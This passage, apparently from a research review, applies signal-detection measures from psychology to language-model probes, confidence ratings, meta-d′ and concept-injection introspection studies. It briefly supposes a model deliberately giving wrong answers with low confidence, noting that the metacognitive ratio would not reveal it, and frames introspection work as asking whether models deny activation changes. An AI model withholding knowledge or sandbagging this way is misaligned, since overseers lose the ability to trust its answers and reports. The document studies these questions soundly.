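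Meyen and colleagues then repeated a landmark experiment by Dehaene and colleagues. Twenty-four people saw a number for 42 milliseconds between two strings of random letters, and then a clearly visible number. Asked whether the hidden number was above or below 5, they were right 54.9% of the time, a d′ of 0.26. When they judged the visible number instead, they answered 12 milliseconds faster if both numbers were on the same side of 5, a highly significant effect. To put the tests on one scale, the researchers split each person's trials at the median reaction time, classifying faster trials as "same side" and slower ones as "different sides". This gave a d′ of 0.25, so the reaction times contained no more information about the hidden number than people's direct answers did.

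Zerweck, Kao and colleagues (2021), in *Number processing outside awareness?*, report that the same group reanalysed 15 influential studies and found no difference in sensitivity between direct and indirect measures in most of them. In their own three experiments, the indirect measure was never more sensitive than the direct one, and it was less sensitive when the masked numbers were easy to see.

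### Ranking the answers to one question

For a language model, the answer to a question serves as the direct test and a probe as the indirect one. Orgad and colleagues reported that models' hidden states carry signals of error while the models are giving wrong answers, and used a probe to pick the best of 30 generated answers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) considered such results only a hint of hidden knowledge. A probe that sorts single statements into true and false may be measuring the model's uncertainty, and a model can detect that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one.

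They therefore defined knowledge by how well a model ranks the possible answers to one question. A scoring function gives each candidate answer a number. For each question,

K = (correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct–incorrect pairs).

K is in effect an AUC calculated within a single question. A K of 1, which the researchers call full knowledge, means that every correct answer outranks every incorrect one. Adding a constant to all the scores leaves K unchanged, so a misplaced criterion, like the one that made the small logic model answer YES to everything, cannot create a gap in K.

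An external scoring function may use only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens. An internal one may also use its hidden states. By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if

average K (an internal function) > average K (the best of all external functions) + Δ,

where Δ is a margin large enough to rule out chance.

The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions, each asking for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. For each question, they generated one answer by greedy decoding and sampled another 1,000 at a temperature of 1. They added the reference answer for the 64% of questions where it was missing. Another language model marked every candidate answer right or wrong.

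The three external scores were the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability that the model would label the answer correct when asked about it. The internal score came from a linear probe applied to the model's hidden state after it processed the question and a candidate answer.

The probe had the highest K in all 12 combinations of model and question type. On average, its K was 40% higher in relative terms than that of the best external score, equivalent to a rise from 0.50 to 0.70. This does not mean that 40% of the facts were hidden. The gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. In a smaller run with Qwen3-32B, using 200 sampled answers per question, it was 12.5%.

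In one example, the question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. The researchers counted both "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" as correct, but Gemma usually answered "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58.

| Candidate | Probability of generating it | Adjusted for length | Probability of calling it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
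| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. When the answers are ranked by their probability of being generated, "Volvo" beats three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" beats none, so K, the fraction of pairs ranked correctly, is 3/8. When Gemma judged the candidates, "Volvo Buses" tied with "BMW Group" for the top score, and a tie does not count as a win. The probe ranked all eight pairs correctly.

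This meets the definition of full knowledge, but it is weak knowledge by ordinary standards. The probe's output is supposed to be the probability that an answer is correct. It was below one half for every candidate, so the probe would have rejected them all if used as a true-or-false classifier. "Volvo" outranked "BMW Group" by only 0.080 to 0.065. As Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge, one wrongly marked candidate can also change whether the definition is met.

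"Volvo Buses" never appeared among Gemma's 1,000 sampled answers. In 9% of questions overall, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model never generated it. If an answer had a 1% chance of appearing on each attempt, the probability of missing it all 1,000 times would be only 0.00004, so its absence is strong evidence that the chance is lower than 1%. But the model would miss an answer with a 0.1% chance 37% of the time, so its absence is only weak evidence against a chance that small. An answer that was never generated is therefore rare under this prompt, but it may be less rare under another.

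The practical gain from the probe was small. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the reference answer to the samples by hand raised it to 32.0%, but this requires already having that answer.

### How fair was the comparison?

This study does well by the standard of Meyen and colleagues because it applies one measure, K, to the same candidates in both tests. It does less well on the information criterion, because the model has to generate an answer from the question alone, whereas the probe reads a state computed after the model has seen the candidate. People, too, can often recognise a name that they could not recall. A fairer comparison for the probe is the model's own verdict on a candidate it has been shown, which was the best external score in every setting. Asking the model to verify answers recovers much of what generation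 misses, especially in Llama, and the 40% gap is what remains after that.

The sensitivity criterion poses a problem for the remaining gap, because only the probe was trained for its test. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 labelled questions and chose the layer that worked best on a further set. They did not optimise the instructions for generating answers, and they say that a carefully written prompt might do significantly better. The prompt that asked the model to verify an answer contained no worked examples.

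The definition also compares an internal function with the best possible external one, but the experiment tested only three external functions. The researchers describe their result as a lower bound because a better internal function than a linear probe might find more knowledge. But the best of three external scores is also a lower bound, so the measured gap could be too large or too small. A researcher could settle this by giving the external function the same advantages as the probe, for instance by training a scorer on the same 2,000 questions, with the probabilities the model produces under many prompts as inputs. On the logic problems of Villuri and colleagues, the larger models' logit margins did almost as well as the probe.

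### What the controls rule out

A trained probe can also succeed without reading the model's knowledge. For example, it might memorise facts from its own training examples. Gekhman and colleagues guarded against this by making sure that no person, product or book appeared in both the training and test questions. They then trained classifiers on the text alone, using either word frequencies or the vectors that enter the model's first layer. These classifiers scored at least 95% on the training set but between 49% and 51% on new questions, where chance was 50%. The probe scored 64%, so the extra information came from the model's processing, though 64% is a modest score.

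The choice of wrong answers also matters. If researchers invent them, the model may assign them low probability, and the probe can succeed by learning which answers the model is likely to give. Gekhman and colleagues used wrong answers that the model had produced. They also took nearly all their training examples from questions the model could answer, because a probe trained on right answers to easy questions and wrong answers to hard ones may learn only which questions are easy. They gave these reasons for the design but did not test whether the problems would have arisen.

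Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, test whether a probe could succeed through its own capacity to learn. The researcher gives the inputs arbitrary labels and trains the same kind of probe on them. If the probe learns these labels nearly as well as the real ones, it is powerful enough to learn the real distinction on its own, so its success is little evidence about the model.

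None of these checks shows that the model uses the information. Showing that would require intervening on its hidden states, as Tiwari and colleagues did. Gekhman and colleagues did not do this, so their result supports only the weakest claim, that the hidden states contain information about correct answers.

Probe results also depend heavily on where in the prompt the probe reads. Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, gave models short texts and asked for yes/no judgements of grammar, stereotyping, reasoning, everyday plausibility and what follows from a story. They put the instruction before the text, put it after the text, or replaced it with four labelled examples. They used one set of probes to predict the correct judgement from the hidden states of the text, and another to predict it from the hidden states of the model's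 answer.

The accuracy of the probes on the text varied by no more than 0.7 percentage points across the three prompts and had little relation to the model's accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.15). The accuracy of the probes on the answer varied by 2.2 points, and its correlation with the model's accuracy was 0.62. When the researchers blocked information flow from the instruction to all later tokens, both the model's accuracy and the information in the answer tokens fell. Blocking only the path from the instruction to the text had little effect on either. A probe on the text can therefore work equally well whether or not the model answers correctly. The intervention shows where instructions act, but it doesn't test whether the model uses the information the probes detect.

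Studies of unanswerable questions have tested whether information that can be decoded from a model affects its output, with mixed results. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) recounts that Slobodkin and colleagues found a set of directions that separated answerable from unanswerable questions about a text, and that erasing those directions made models worse at declining to answer. Sanyal and colleagues found a direction that tracked whether a model treated a mathematical problem as solvable, but pushing the hidden states along it did not change the final answers. Both properties were easy to decode, and decoding alone would not have shown which one affected the output.

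### Separate directions for knowing and saying

Xiros and colleagues trained two kinds of probe, using 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants, which lacked a necessary fact or contained a contradiction. The knowledge probe predicted whether a problem was solvable, and the verbalization probe predicted whether the model's written solution treated it as solvable, as judged by another language model. Across seven models, the AUC was 0.66 to 0.87 for the knowledge probe and 0.83 to 0.94 for the verbalization probe.

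The two directions were different, with cosine similarities between 0.26 and 0.65 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular). When models invented solutions to unsolvable problems instead of pointing out the flaw, the verbalization score changed more than the knowledge score. Hints that a problem might be unsolvable also mainly affected verbalization. With the stronger of two hints, only Gemma's verbalization probe changed its prediction on 55% of the unsolvable problems, and only its knowledge probe did on 8%. The researchers conclude that models often represent the flaw but fail to express it, and report that steering along these directions made models better at declining.

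The labels account for some of this contrast. The "knowledge" label is the true status of the problem, so the probe may pick up any feature that goes with a missing fact, whether or not the model registers that the problem cannot be solved. The true status also stays the same whatever the prompt says. The researchers trained each probe on hidden states from all the prompts together, which teaches the knowledge probe to ignore hints and the verbalization probe to follow them. The two directions are also less separate than they may sound. In the 4,096 dimensions of the Llama model's hidden states, two random directions would usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so even 0.26 is a considerable overlap.

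A similar difficulty affects *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026), which studied what a model represents about a user's request before it replies. The study sorted requests into eight classes by whether they needed outside information, whether they needed calculation or other processing, and whether they would change something in the world, such as by making a booking. Probes on four models, trained on 1,600 labelled requests, identified the correct class for 92.5% to 94.8% of 920 new ones. When given an explanation of the scheme and four worked examples, the models themselves chose the correct class only 54.4% to 69.5% of the time.

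The scheme has conventions that a model could not guess and might not learn from one prompt. For instance, "Find a hotel" counts as a request that changes nothing, even if the user plainly means to book. The probes could learn such conventions from 1,600 examples, while the models had only four. A text-only baseline shows how much this difference matters. A classifier trained on the same 1,600 requests, using only fragments of words and phrases and no language model, scored 86.0%, which also beat all four models' stated answers. Its advantage is not evidence of hidden knowledge, because it had no access to the models. For Llama, that advantage accounts for 18 of the 26 percentage points between the probe and the stated answers.

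The probes did detect more in the hidden states than surface cues from the wording. On 220 requests with misleading wording, such as one that asked for a figure from a report called "Current Stock" but already included that figure, they scored 58% to 62%, against 36% to 39% for the text-only classifiers. Choo and colleagues accept that the models might express the same distinctions under other prompts or training, and that the study did not test whether the models use these distinctions when choosing tools.

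### Failing to retrieve an answer

If a study met all these standards, with equal training for the probe and the model's answers and an intervention showing that the model uses the information, a remaining gap would show that the model fails to express something it has. The gap alone would not show withholding, which also requires an instruction, an incentive or a trained policy.

Nothing in Gekhman and colleagues' setup suggests any of these. The researchers prompted Llama and Mistral to do their best to find the correct answer, and the questions were about authors and record labels, topics that no developer has an obvious reason to suppress. They compare the effect to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. They suggest that post-training may concentrate probability on a single answer, or favour fluent answers over accurate ones, so that a correct answer becomes improbable even though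 the model can still recognise it as correct. Either process would be a side effect of training for something else. The researchers did not test these explanations, but both are compatible with a model that ranks "Volvo Buses" first and answers "BMW".

A gap between internal evidence and expression can arise even without post-training. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch on classical Chinese texts and did no further training. Its perplexity, which is higher when a model finds a text less predictable, averaged 31 on 92 descriptions of real historical events and 75 on 92 descriptions of invented ones. Yet phrases of uncertainty appeared in 3.5% of its answers to questions outside its training material, compared with 8.3% of its answers to familiar ones.

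Comparing these two measures directly is the mistake that Meyen and colleagues describe, because they are on different scales. The difference in perplexity has a p-value of about one in ten billion, but its size (1.04 standard deviations) implies that an invented event would have higher perplexity than a real one only about 77% of the time, if the values were normally distributed. The phrases are also a poor test of what the model detects. In classical texts, a courtier may say "This foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed and confident answer. The model learned the phrase along with the rest of the style, and nothing in its training connected those words to its own ignorance.

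## Does a model's stated confidence track what it gets right?

The small model trained on classical Chinese wrote phrases of uncertainty that had little to do with what it knew. Current chatbots give a numerical confidence rating when asked, and researchers can check whether the rating is higher when the answer is right. Psychologists make the same comparison to test whether people can tell when they know something.

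### Knowledge that feels like guessing

In the 1980s, Cheesman and Merikle distinguished two thresholds for perception. A stimulus is below the objective threshold if people identify it no better than chance. It is below the subjective threshold if they identify it better than chance but say they did not perceive it. *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of the field, describes people in the second case as lacking metaknowledge. The choice of threshold can reverse the conclusion from the same data. *New methods, old questions* explains that researchers who use an objective threshold treat any d′ above zero as a sign of awareness, while those who use a subjective threshold treat it as a sign of unconscious perception if the person reports no awareness.

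Dienes and colleagues applied the subjective approach to learning and proposed two criteria for implicit knowledge. Knowledge is implicit under the guessing criterion if people score above chance on the trials where they say they are guessing. It is implicit under the zero-correlation criterion if their confidence is unrelated to their accuracy.

The guessing criterion is subject to the problem of the criterion, since a person with faint conscious evidence may still call the answer a guess. The zero-correlation criterion is less affected because it compares a person's ratings only with each other. Null results on either criterion need careful interpretation. In *Bidirectional Transfer between Metaphorical Related Domains in Implicit Learning of Form-Meaning Connections*, people who rated their confidence at 50% did not score significantly above chance in any of four conditions. With 16 people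 in each condition, this result could not rule out a small amount of unconscious knowledge. The researchers therefore also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data.

An apparent gap between performance and awareness can disappear once researchers calculate what perfect self-knowledge would look like. In *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes*, people with normal sight seemed to need a stronger stimulus to be aware of it than to identify it. A computational analysis showed that the effective thresholds for awareness and identification were essentially the same, and that people's ratings were close to ideal given how well they performed. The standard measure of confidence, meta-d′, uses a similar calculation.

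### Building meta-d′

In psychology, a type 1 task is to tell two stimuli apart, and a type 2 task is to tell one's own right answers from wrong ones. d′ measures type 1 sensitivity. The simplest measure of type 2 sensitivity is the type 2 AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, which meets the zero-correlation criterion.

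The type 2 AUC does not depend on whether someone generally gives high or low ratings, but it rises with d′, because a person with better evidence has more to base a rating on. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) therefore separates metacognitive sensitivity from metacognitive efficiency, which is sensitivity relative to a given level of performance. To measure efficiency, researchers use meta-d′, which Maniscalco and Lau introduced in 2012. It is the d′ that would produce the observed ratings if the person rated their confidence using all the evidence behind the answer.

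Suppose a person decides on each trial whether stimulus A or stimulus B appeared. As before, the evidence x has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of −d′/2 for A and +d′/2 for B, and the person answers B when x is above zero. An ideal observer would base confidence on the same x, giving a high rating whenever x is further than some distance t from zero. If this observer's sensitivity is m, then

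P(high rating | right answer) = Φ(m/2 − t) / Φ(m/2)

P(high rating | wrong answer) = Φ(−m/2 − t) / Φ(−m/2).

The researcher puts the observed proportions on the left and solves for m and t, where m is meta-d′. With more than two ratings, or a criterion away from zero, the researcher searches for the values that make the observed ratings most probable.

For example, a person with a d′ of 2 and a neutral criterion is right 84% of the time. Suppose this person gives high confidence ratings to 47% of their right answers and 20% of their wrong ones.

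| | Right answers rated high | Wrong answers rated high |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer with d′ = 2 and t = 1 | 59% | 14% |
| The person, whose d′ is 2 | 47% | 20% |
| Ideal observer with d′ = 1.2 and t = 1 | 47% | 20% |

The person's ratings match those of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1.2, so meta-d′ is 1.2 and meta-d′/d′ is 0.6. Reluctance to give high ratings cannot explain the shortfall, because an ideal observer with a d′ of 2 who rated only 47% of right answers high would rate about 8% of wrong answers high, not 20%.

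A ratio of 1 means the ratings reflect all the evidence behind the answers, and a ratio of 0 means they carry no information about which answers are right. *Metacognitive ability predicts learning cue-stimulus associations in the absence of external feedback* notes that the ratio can also exceed 1, for instance if a person gains more information after answering.

Like the simple d′, the standard version of meta-d′ assumes normal distributions of equal width. It also needs a lot of data. In that study, 45 of the 65 participants never used at least one of the 24 combinations of stimulus, answer and rating, so the analysis had to fill the empty cells with small artificial counts. More fundamentally, later work, including Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, has challenged the ratio's supposed independence from task performance and from any general tendency towards high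 ratings. Rahnev compared the available measures in 2025 and still considered the ratio a good default.

### Three models on three tasks

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on tasks with two possible answers, as meta-d′ requires. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. They rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. Each model did 20,000 trials of the sentiment task, where d′ was very high, and 10,000 trials of each of the other two.

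| Task | Model | d′ | Meta-d′ | Ratio | Type 2 AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
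| | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

Every ratio was reliably below 1, so none of the models' ratings reflected all the evidence behind their answers. But every ratio was also well above zero, so none of the models' knowledge would count as implicit by the zero-correlation criterion. There was also no sign of successful guessing. In the sentiment task, DeepSeek and Mistral were right less than half the time when they gave the lowest rating, although they gave it on fewer than 2% of trials.

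The results also show why it matters to correct for d′. GPT-5's ratio did not differ significantly between tasks, but its type 2 AUC ranged from 0.73 to 0.87, which on its own might suggest that it judged its answers much better in some tasks than in others. The correction can even reverse a comparison. DeepSeek on sentiment had a higher AUC but a lower ratio than Mistral on speech and writing.

Ranking the models from this table would be risky. GPT-5 reasoned before it answered, whereas DeepSeek ran with its reasoning mode off. Outside the sentiment task, the models used only part of the rating scale. The researchers also scored sentiment against human labels. If a label is wrong, a confident correct answer counts as a confident error and lowers the ratio.

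### Why calibration error misleads

Most evaluations of models' confidence report calibration instead. A model is well calibrated if it is right 80% of the time when it says it is 80% confident. To calculate the expected calibration error, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n<sub>b</sub>/N) × |accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|,

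where n<sub>b</sub> is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total.

A second paper by Cacioli, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), gives an example in which the model with the lower calibration error is worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Model A reports 90% confidence on every answer and is right 90% of the time, so its calibration error is zero. Model B is right 80% of the time, and reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong, so its calibration error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60, or 0.16. But model B's lower confidence identifies every wrong answer, which gives it a type 2 AUC of 1. Model A's is 0.5, because its confidence never changes.

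### Questions with no fixed alternatives

Meta-d′ does not apply to open questions, such as who wrote a certain book, because the model isn't choosing between two stimuli. Researchers have sometimes treated right and wrong answers as the two stimuli. Cacioli did this in an early version of his paper but now argues that it makes the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ meaningless. Both measures then come from the same table of correctness against confidence, so their ratio is close to 1 whatever the model does.

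He replaced it with a measure from information theory,

I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness),

which is the share of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right that the confidence removes. He applied it to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which answered 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures, for 224,000 answers in all. On trivia at a temperature of 1, confidence removed 30% of the uncertainty for the base version of Llama-3-8B, 26% for its instruction-tuned version, 21% for Mistral and 15% for Gemma-2. For all four models it was least informative on science and technology.

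If a system keeps only the most confident half of a model's answers, accuracy rises from 48% to 74% for the base Llama model but only from 63% to 80% for Gemma-2, the most accurate of the four.

This study again measured confidence as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens rather than a number the model stated, so its results concern only the evidence available for a report. They also depend on accurate scoring. Earlier versions of the paper reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence. Cacioli withdrew this claim after discovering that his automatic scorer had missed 53% of one model's correct answers but only 26% of another's, mainly because it failed on long answers. With corrected labels, the rank correlation between accuracy and informativeness was −0.80 on trivia and zero on a second set of questions. The trivia result is weak evidence because it comes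 from only four models. The corrected labels also changed a second result: confidence varied more across right answers than wrong ones in only two of the four models, whereas his first study had found this in every case.

An average over many topics can hide large differences in how well a model's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) collected answers and confidence ratings from 33 models on 1,500 exam questions. One model had a type 2 AUC of 0.712 overall, but 0.889 on applied subjects and 0.485, about chance, on natural science.

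### The rating scale

Models asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 use very few of the values. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models on exam questions, mathematics problems and questions about common misconceptions. For each model, three values made up between 78% and 92% of ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often gave a rating of 95, and was right on 85% of those questions.

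Models still favored multiples of five when the scale had an unusual range. On a scale from 3 to 38, multiples of five made up at least 58% of each model's ratings, and one model gave ratings clearly outside the range 21% of the time. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, with 60 meaning no confidence at all, the ratings stayed near the top instead of spreading out. Dai and Wang also examined the token probabilities of two models, in which multiples of five received more than 92% of the probability on a 0–100 scale and less than 70% on a 0–20 scale. They suggest that such numbers are common in training text and that the ratings partly reflect this frequency.

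This clustering also makes calibration error sensitive to how the answers are binned. For GPT-5.2 on exam questions, the same answers and ratings gave an error of 0.082 with bins of equal width and 0.051 with bins containing equal numbers of answers.

Dai and Wang recommend the 0–20 scale, which gave a higher meta-d′/d′ than 0–100 in all six models and in a seventh added as a check. The ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama-4-Maverick. But Cacioli's objection applies here, because d′ and meta-d′ as Dai and Wang define them both depend on how often right and wrong answers exceed a confidence threshold, so neither independently measures the evidence behind the answers. A fixed threshold also falls differently among the numbers a model uses most often on each scale. The study shows that the scale changes what a model reports, but its ratios are not comparable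 with those of Servajean and Servajean.

### A separate signal about errors?

Psychologists disagree about where confidence comes from. On a first-order account, confidence is based on the same evidence that selected the answer, which in a language model would be the probabilities of the answer's tokens. On a second-order account, the system evaluates its answer using partly separate evidence. The accounts differ over error detection. Under greedy decoding, the token probabilities can show that a choice was close, but only a second evaluation could favour a different one.

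For simple choices, the evidence behind a model's answer also seems to contain the information needed to judge whether the answer is right. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks such as judging which of two patches had more contrast. As the difference became clearer, the logit margin between the answers grew on correct trials and shrank on errors. Signal detection theory predicts this, because noise that causes an error on an easy trial will usually push the evidence only just past the boundary between the two answers. The full pattern did not appear in complex visual reasoning.

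*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), from a related group, looked for a second-order signal in factual recall. The researchers had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and rate its confidence in each answer. They then showed it its own answer, asked whether that answer was correct, and let it try again. Gemma marked 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones as correct. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% on the second attempt.

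The researchers compared three predictors of whether Gemma would approve a wrong answer. The answer's log-probability did no better than chance (AUC 0.48), and stated confidence did better (0.74). A probe reading the hidden state at the line break just after the answer did best (0.96). The line break comes before the request to check the answer, and a transformer's hidden states cannot draw on later tokens, so the probe was reading an evaluation the model had already made. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), an earlier paper, had likewise found that models store a representation of confidence while answering, before anyone asks for a rating.

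To test whether the model uses this evaluation, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages, which lowered Gemma's d′ for detecting errors from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring only the line break's original hidden state in a middle layer raised d′ to 0.89. Removing that state from an otherwise intact model had no effect, apparently because the answer's last token carried the same information. Probes could also predict the verdict from the token after the line break, but restoring the state there had no effect.

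These results are good evidence that the verdict draws on more than the answer's log-probability, but weaker evidence that the extra information concerns whether the answer is right. Most of the predictions were of Gemma's own verdict, and stated confidence was no better than log-probability at predicting whether the first answer was right (0.74 against 0.76). Log-probability is also an imperfect measure of first-order evidence, because a model may divide its probability among several wordings of one answer. The most direct evidence comes from the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed. The probe predicted which changes would succeed with an AUC of 0.61, against 0.48 for the best combination of the model's visible responses. The same test in Qwen 2.5 7B gave 0.77 and 0.57.

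Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found a similar split. Four models answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first and rated their confidence, then decided whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Ratings in words predicted that decision better than they predicted correctness, with a median difference in AUC of 0.13. Log-probabilities predicted both about equally well. After Kumaran removed what the ratings shared with log-probabilities, what remained still predicted the decision but was almost unrelated to correctness. A model's stated confidence may therefore partly describe how ready it is to stand by its answer.

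Researchers can measure confidence without asking for ratings. In *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, 11 models could either answer a question or pass it to a teammate whose ability they had seen. Some models delegated too often and others too rarely, but this reflects their threshold for delegating. To measure how well the models could tell which questions they would get right, the researchers correlated each choice with whether the model had answered that question correctly in an earlier test. The correlation was significant for most models, but the highest was 0.32, and surface cues such as the length of the question could explain part of it.

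### What a low ratio means

DeepSeek's ratio of 0.65 on speech and writing shows that its confidence ratings did not reflect some of the evidence behind its answers. This loss could come from a preference for round numbers, a coarse scale, unstable use of the ratings, or ratings that partly express readiness to commit, none of which is withholding. A model would also have a low ratio if a developer had trained it to sound certain or a user had told it to rate every answer 95, so the ratio alone is not enough to identify the cause.

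A high ratio would not rule out withholding, because the ratio is calculated relative to the model's answers and leaves out any evidence that doesn't affect them. The small logic model that answered YES to everything has a d′ of zero and an undefined ratio, although its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions very well. A model that deliberately gave some wrong answers would lower its d′, and if it also gave those answers low confidence ratings, its ratio could be close to 1 or even higher.

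## Do models notice changes to their own activations and deny it?

In concept injection, the experimenter adds a vector representing a concept to a model's hidden states while it runs, then asks whether the model notices anything. The experimenter knows on every trial whether a vector was added, so each yes is either a hit or a false alarm. The text can be identical with and without the injection, so that any difference in the answers must come from the change to the activations. When researchers study what a model knows about record labels or logic, by contrast, they have to infer from a probe that the information is there.

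### Asking Claude about injected thoughts

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested Claude models made by the AI company Anthropic. To get a vector for bread, Lindsey recorded the hidden state at one layer after the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average state for 100 other words:

v = h(bread) − mean h(other words)

h′ = h + αv,

where h′ is the altered hidden state and α is the strength of the injection. The prompt told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half the trials. It then asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. The injection began just before the question and continued throughout the reply.

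A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent reply, claimed to detect a thought and then named the right concept. The claim had to come first because injecting "bread" makes a model more likely to write about bread, and a model that had already done so could infer the injection from its own words.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. No production model claimed to detect a thought on any of 100 control trials. If 20% were the hit rate, d′ and the criterion would both be about 1.7 after a log-linear correction for zero false alarms. An observer with the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion would detect about 80% of the injections and give false alarms on about 20% of control trials.

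These values are rough. The true hit rate may be higher than 20%, because a reply that claimed detection but named the wrong concept counted as a failure. The sensitivity may be lower than it looks. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would have about a one in 20 chance of producing no false alarms in 100 trials, and its d′ would be only about 1.0.

### A signal that fades before the output

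In Lindsey's design, the injection was still active while the model answered. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) removed it before asking the question. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model with 64 layers, and injected the vector into layers 21 to 42 while the model processed a first exchange. Both sides of that exchange were fixed, so the model's reply contained no clues about the injection. A transformer stores intermediate results for each token and uses them when processing later tokens, and the injection could affect the answer only through these stored results.

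The researchers read the probability of "yes" from the logits, averaging over nine concepts and ten versions of each vector. By default, it was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. They then added a document to the first exchange. It explained how earlier hidden states can influence later tokens and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability rose to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. Treating these probabilities as false-alarm and hit rates gives the following values.

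| Prompt | Yes, no injection | Yes, injection | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| Explanatory document | 0.8% | 39.9% | 2.2 | 1.3 |

The document made the model more likely to say yes in general, but this change of criterion cannot explain the result. If d′ had stayed at 0.1 while false alarms rose to 0.8%, hits would have risen only to about 1.1%. Adding a constant to the logit margin large enough to raise false alarms from 0.2% to 0.8% would also have raised hits only from 0.3% to about 1.2%. The average probabilities imply that the injection moved the margin by about 0.4 without the document and 4.4 with it. Because of rounding, d′ without the document could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.3, but this uncertainty is far too small to account for the difference.

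The document contained no information about whether the researchers had injected anything on a given trial. It lengthened the text that received the injection, but meaningless filler of the same length had only a minor effect with this wording of the question.

To find out where the signal was lost, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to hidden states from earlier layers. The difference between injected and control trials appeared at about layer 48 and peaked around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100%. It then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. This happened with every kind of prompt, including the default one, so the late hidden states differed between the two kinds of trial even when the answers barely did. The lens treats unfinished processing as if it were the final state,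 so the high reading does not mean that the model had settled on "yes" and then changed its answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues report that *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found a similar late drop in two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B.

The amount of information about the injection that reached the output varied greatly across the 24 prompts tested. Accuracy, averaged over injected and control trials, was 50.1% with the default prompt and 84% with the best one, which asked vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" and came with the meaningless filler. A prompt that wrongly said the researchers had fine-tuned the model worked about as well as one that correctly described the injection, so the model did not need an accurate description of what had been done to it. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document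 had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Accuracy below 50% means that the injection made the model less likely to answer "yes", so its answers still carried information about the injection.

### A circuit behind the default "no"

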